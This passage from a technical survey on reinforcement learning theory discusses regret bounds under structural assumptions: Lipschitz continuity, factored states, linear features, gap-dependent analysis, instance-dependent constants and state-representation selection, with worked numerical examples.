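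With the constants from the proof, two actions, H = L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the regret bound falls below T after about 23 million steps, using eight intervals. The bound gets worse quickly as the number of state coordinates d grows, because dividing each coordinate into n intervals gives n^d cells. For α = 1, the exponent of T becomes (2d+1)/(2d+2). With ten coordinates it is 21/22, and a million steps are enough for fewer than two intervals per coordinate.

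Lakshmanan and co-authors lowered the exponent from 3/4 to 2/3 for one-dimensional states in 2015, as Ok, Proutiere and Tranos report in *Exploration in Structured Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The lower bound in the UCCRL paper is only of order √(HAT).

The condition on transitions holds only if the moves are noisy enough for the next-state distributions of nearby states to overlap. If an action moves every state by exactly 0.1, two nearby states lead to two different points, and the 1-norm distance between their distributions is 2, however close the states are.

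A weaker condition, under which nearby states only have to lead to nearby states, can make learning very slow. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs* (2024) considers K trials of H steps each, in which every step multiplies the state by a constant L_p. With L_p = 2, a tiny difference at the start doubles at every step, so the final reward depends very sensitively on the first choice. The regret is then at least of order

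L_p^(d(H−2)/(d+2)) · K^((d+1)/(d+2)),

where d is the dimension of the state. For d = 1 and L_p = 2, the first factor is about 10 with 12 steps per trial and 1,024 with 32 steps.

If L is too large, UCCRL remains correct but learns more slowly. If L is too small, the confidence set may exclude the true MDP, and the guarantee no longer holds. A user who doesn't know L and α can run UCCRL with several candidate values and keep those that collect the most reward, but the proven regret bound then grows from T^(3/4) to T^(4/5) for α = 1. UCCRL also has the same inefficient planning step as REGAL.

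### Factored states

In many MDPs, each state is a combination of variables. Suppose an operator looks after ten machines in a ring, each either working or broken, and can restart one machine or none at each step. The MDP has 1,024 states and 11 actions, so it has 11,264 state-action pairs. If a machine's next condition depends only on its own condition, its left neighbour's condition and the operator's action, there are 2 × 2 × 11 = 44 cases per machine and 440 in total. An MDP with this kind of structure is called a factored MDP.

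The learner knows which variables influence which, but not the probabilities. It keeps one count for each of the 440 cases, and every step adds an observation for each of the ten machines. The probability of a next state is the product of the probabilities for the individual machines. The 1-norm error of such a product is at most the sum of the errors of its factors, so the regret is also a sum over the variables:

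D · Σ √(Sᵢ·Xᵢ·T), up to logarithms.

Sᵢ is the number of values of variable i, and Xᵢ is the number of combinations of values of the variables that influence it. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, proved a bound of this form for trials of fixed length. Xu and Tewari (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, proved one for average reward.

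For the ten machines, the sum is 10 × √(2 × 44) × √T ≈ 94√T, whereas the factor S√A in UCRL2's bound is about 3,400. With 20 machines, these factors rise to about 260 and 4.8 million.

The diameter can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ten independent copies of the two-state example, played at the same time, form an MDP with 1,024 states. No policy can keep a copy in x, and even with the slowest actions each copy spends only half its time there. All ten are in x together about once in 1,024 steps. Each copy has a diameter of 10, but the diameter of the joint MDP exceeds 1,500.

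*Improved Exploration in Factored Average-Reward MDPs* (Talebi, Jonsson and Maillard, 2020) largely removes this problem with the algorithm DBN-UCRL. The algorithm gives each variable its own Bernstein intervals, and its regret bound uses a factored version of the local diameter from UCRL3, which is the longest expected travel time between possible next states. If the MDP consists of independent copies, the bound is the sum of the bounds for the copies, each with its own diameter. In experiments on linked copies of RiverSwim and on a network administration task, DBN-UCRL had much lower regret than earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees.

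Using similarity between states can reduce the data needed without reducing the computation. DBN-UCRL's planner goes through all states one by one, and twenty machines with two possible conditions each would give about a million states. Xu and Tewari's algorithm assumes access to a separate procedure that solves the planning problem.

Listing a variable that has no influence makes the learner need more data but doesn't make it incorrect. If the user omits a variable that matters, the estimates average over its values and may never become correct. Rosenberg and Mansour (2020) designed an algorithm that learns which variables matter while it plays. Talebi and colleagues knew of no other algorithm with a regret bound when the relevant variables aren't given in advance.

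### Linear features

In a linear MDP, the learner knows a vector φ(s,a) of d numbers, called features, for each pair. Rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these numbers:

r(s,a) = Σ φᵢ(s,a)·θᵢ and p(s′|s,a) = Σ φᵢ(s,a)·μᵢ(s′), with both sums over i from 1 to d.

The μᵢ are unknown functions of the next state, shared by all state-action pairs. If a pair's features are positive and sum to 1, one can think of its transition distribution as a mixture of d unknown distributions in known proportions. An ordinary MDP is the case d = SA, in which every pair has its own coordinate in the feature vector.

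Pairs with the same rewards and the same next states can share a position, so d can be as small as the number of classes. Equivalence as Asadi and colleagues define it is not enough for this. For example, in a grid where every move succeeds, the moves together lead to every cell. Their next-state distributions cannot all be mixtures of fewer distributions than there are cells, so d is at least the number of cells.

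The transition probabilities still contain d unknown numbers for every next state, far too many to estimate in a large MDP. A planner only needs expected values, however, and for any function V of the next state

Σ p(s′|s,a)·V(s′) = Σ φᵢ(s,a)·wᵢ, where wᵢ = Σ μᵢ(s′)·V(s′).

The learner can estimate the d numbers wᵢ by linear regression on all its past steps, whichever states they came from. The error margin for a pair is proportional to

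√( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a) ), with Λ = λI + Σ φ(sₜ,aₜ)φ(sₜ,aₜ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over past steps, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. If every pair has its own position in the vector, this is 1/√(N(s,a) + λ), the familiar dependence on the visit count. In general, it is small if past steps had similar features.

Extended value iteration needs an estimate of the whole model, so it does not extend to linear MDPs. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) instead discounts future rewards and clips the span of the values, as FOCUS does.

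For the clipping, earlier work on linear MDPs had to find the smallest value over all states, which is impossible if there are infinitely many. Hong and Tewari showed that the smallest value over the visited states is enough, with a modified value iteration that controls the effect of changes in the clipping level. The running time then does not depend on the number of states, and the regret is of order

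sp(h*)·√(d³T), up to logarithms.

The bound does not include S, A or the diameter. The learner must know the span or an upper limit on it, and if it knows only an upper limit, the regret grows in proportion to that limit. The cited lower bound is d·√(sp(h*)·T), which leaves an open gap of a factor of √(sp(h*)·d), or about 6 for d = 10 and a span of 4.

The method has no advantage without real similarity between state-action pairs. In the two-state example, d = SA = 4 and the span is 4, so the method's bound is 32·√T, compared with about 28·√T for UCRL2's DS√(AT).

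In a linear mixture MDP, by contrast, the learner knows d complete transition models and must learn the proportions in which the true MDP mixes them. It can estimate the true transition model, so extended value iteration works. Hong and Tewari mention that Chae and co-authors have also applied discounting with clipped values to this case.

### Individual gaps in linear MDPs

For linear MDPs with trials of fixed length, there are also bounds that grow only logarithmically. As before, the learner plays K trials of H steps, and Δ_min is the smallest positive gap of an action. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analysed LSVI-UCB++, an optimistic algorithm that gives noisier observations less weight in its regression. Its expected regret is of order

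d²H³/Δ_min + d⁶H⁵,

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bounds for linear MDPs were of order d³H⁵/Δ_min.

The proof resembles Jaksch and colleagues' argument for bad episodes. Let N be the number of trials in which the learner makes a mistake, and X the sum of its overestimates at the first mistake of each of these trials. An optimistic learner makes a mistake only if it overestimates the action by at least Δ_min, so X ≥ Δ_min·N. The error margins limit X to about d·√(H³N) + d⁶H⁵. The two inequalities together give the bound. Zhang and colleagues count each trial from its first mistake onwards, which leaves out the earlier steps, at which the learner still played optimally.

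With d = 10, the second term of the bound exceeds the whole earlier bound unless Δ_min is below about 0.001. The new bound is therefore an improvement only for MDPs with very small gaps.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that for any learner there is a linear MDP in which the expected regret is at least of order

dH³·log(K)/Δ_min.

This requires K ≥ (dH³/Δ_min²)², or 64 trillion trials for d = 10, H = 20 and Δ_min = 0.1. The lower bound has the same factors H³ and log(K) as the upper bound, but is smaller by a factor of d.

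This factor is unavoidable for a broad class of optimistic algorithms, those that estimate values by regression and keep adding a bonus proportional to the error margin above. Each has regret of at least order d²H³/Δ_min in some linear MDP if the run is long enough. LSVI-UCB++ is one of them, so a better analysis could not remove its factor of d². A learner that reaches the general lower bound would have to explore differently. Chen and colleagues suspected that optimism similarly increases regret in MDPs without features.

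### Fewer confusing MDPs

The worst-case bounds show how a rule reduces the number of things to learn. What the rule is worth in a particular MDP M is easier to see from K(M), the smallest constant in front of log(T) that any consistent learner can achieve there. Ok and colleagues worked out K(M) for any known class of MDPs, provided that M is ergodic. Their K(M) is the minimum of

Σ η(s,a)·Δ*(s,a), with the sum over all pairs,

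where the learner plays each suboptimal pair η(s,a)·log(T) times. The η must satisfy one condition for every confusing MDP M′ in the class, meaning one that looks the same as M under optimal play but has entirely different optimal policies:

Σ η(s,a)·KL(s,a) ≥ 1.

KL(s,a) is the average evidence against M′ from one visit to (s,a). A smaller class contains fewer confusing MDPs, which means fewer conditions, so the minimum cannot increase.

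In the unstructured class, each suboptimal pair has its own condition. The only suboptimal pair in the two-state example is the wrong action in x. Its chance of reaching y is 0.1, but in the closest confusing MDP it is just above 0.15. Each play provides 0.0109 of evidence against that MDP, so the learner needs about 92·log(T) plays. Each play adds 0.2 to the regret, so K(M) is about 18.

Now suppose the learner knows that the two chances of reaching y always add up to 0.25. An MDP that matches the true one on the good action must then also match it on the wrong action. No confusing MDPs remain, so K(M) is 0. The learner finds out all it needs by playing the good action, so its regret need not keep growing with log(T).

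Smoothness does not usually go this far, but it can remove S and A from K(M). Ok and colleagues prove that without structure, K(M) is at most of order

(sp(h*) + 1)²·SA/Δ_min,

where Δ_min is the smallest positive Bellman gap. For MDPs with Lipschitz continuous rewards and transitions, it is at most of order

(sp(h*) + 1)³·S_lip·A_lip/Δ_min².

S_lip and A_lip depend only on how quickly the rewards and transitions change. The Lipschitz formula has an additional factor of (sp(h*) + 1)/Δ_min. With the span of 4 and gap of 0.2 from the two-state example, that factor is 25, so the Lipschitz formula gives the smaller value only if S_lip·A_lip is less than SA/25.

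Ok and colleagues also designed an algorithm, DEL, that reaches K(M) for any known class. In each round, DEL must solve an optimisation problem like the one that defines K(M), which is feasible only for simple classes. They give an easier version for Lipschitz MDPs, and its regret did not seem to grow with S or A in their preliminary experiments.

They do not expect worst-case lower bounds to show the value of structure equally well, because the MDPs that cause the worst regret are compatible with many kinds of structure. In the hard MDP of Jaksch and colleagues, for instance, the good action differs from the others by only a small ε, which smoothness conditions allow.

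Boone and Maillard extended K(M) to MDPs that are communicating but not ergodic, where the learner must also travel to the pairs it tests. They showed that K(M) is very hard to compute in general. Even checking whether given values of η meet all the conditions is coNP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This makes it difficult to design a learner that uses a known class optimally outside the ergodic case.

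### When the right representation is unknown

Often the user has several candidate descriptions of the state and doesn't know which is right. A robot's software might use only the latest camera image, the last two images, or a few extracted features. Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2013), in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, study J candidates, assuming that at least one turns the problem into an MDP and nothing about the others.

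Their algorithm works in stages of doubling length. In a stage of τ steps, it does the following:

1. It spends τ^(2/3) steps on exploration, in which it runs UCRL2 with each candidate for an equal share of the time.
2. It subtracts an allowance from each candidate's average reward. The allowance is based on UCRL2's square-root bound.
3. It continues with the candidate that has the highest result, for as long as the rewards stay above that value. Otherwise it moves on to the next candidate.

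The algorithm never identifies the correct candidate, and it doesn't need to, because using a wrong one does no harm if it earns as much reward as the correct one would.

The regret is of order T^(2/3). In a stage of τ steps, exploration adds at most τ^(2/3) to the regret. After τ^(2/3) steps of exploration, the algorithm's estimate of the achievable average reward is accurate to within about τ^(−1/3), and an error of this size over τ steps adds another τ^(2/3). A follow-up by Maillard, Nguyen, Ortner and Ryabko improved on this rate.

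In practice, the test in the third step has no effect for a very long time. With ten candidates of two states and two actions each, the allowance is so large that no candidate can fail until a stage has more than 10¹⁶ steps. The algorithm also has to guess the unknown diameter D, and a guess that grows like log(T) adds a constant of up to 2^D to the regret.

At least one of the candidates must also be right. Maillard and colleagues consider it difficult to compete with the best of several wrong candidates without further assumptions about them.

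### Linear optimal values are not enough

Assuming a linear MDP is strong because it constrains every transition probability. A weaker assumption is that only the optimal action values are linear in known features. The optimal action value is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The learner would then have to find only d numbers, which seems no harder than linear regression.

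But the learner doesn't have suitable data for the regression, because the rewards it collects after an action depend on how it plays from then on, and it doesn't play optimally yet. This isn't a problem in a linear MDP, where the action values of every policy are linear in the features. The weaker assumption guarantees this only for the optimal policy.

The difference shows up even in the two-state example. Let the feature be 0 for the good action in x, −0.05 for the wrong one and 1 for both actions in y. The optimal action values are then exactly 4 times the feature, plus a constant. If a learner always plays the wrong action, the values of the two actions in x differ by 5 times the difference in their features, while the values of the actions in y and the good action in x differ by 4.75 times the difference in theirs. No single multiple of the feature, plus a constant, fits that learner's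 action values.

In an MDP this small, the learner can ignore the feature, but in a large one it has nothing else to rely on. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz et al., 2021) is about planning, which means choosing good actions with the help of a model or simulator. A learner without a model or simulator faces a task that is at least as hard.

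Additional structure can make such problems tractable. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for MDPs with both a factored state and a linear value function.
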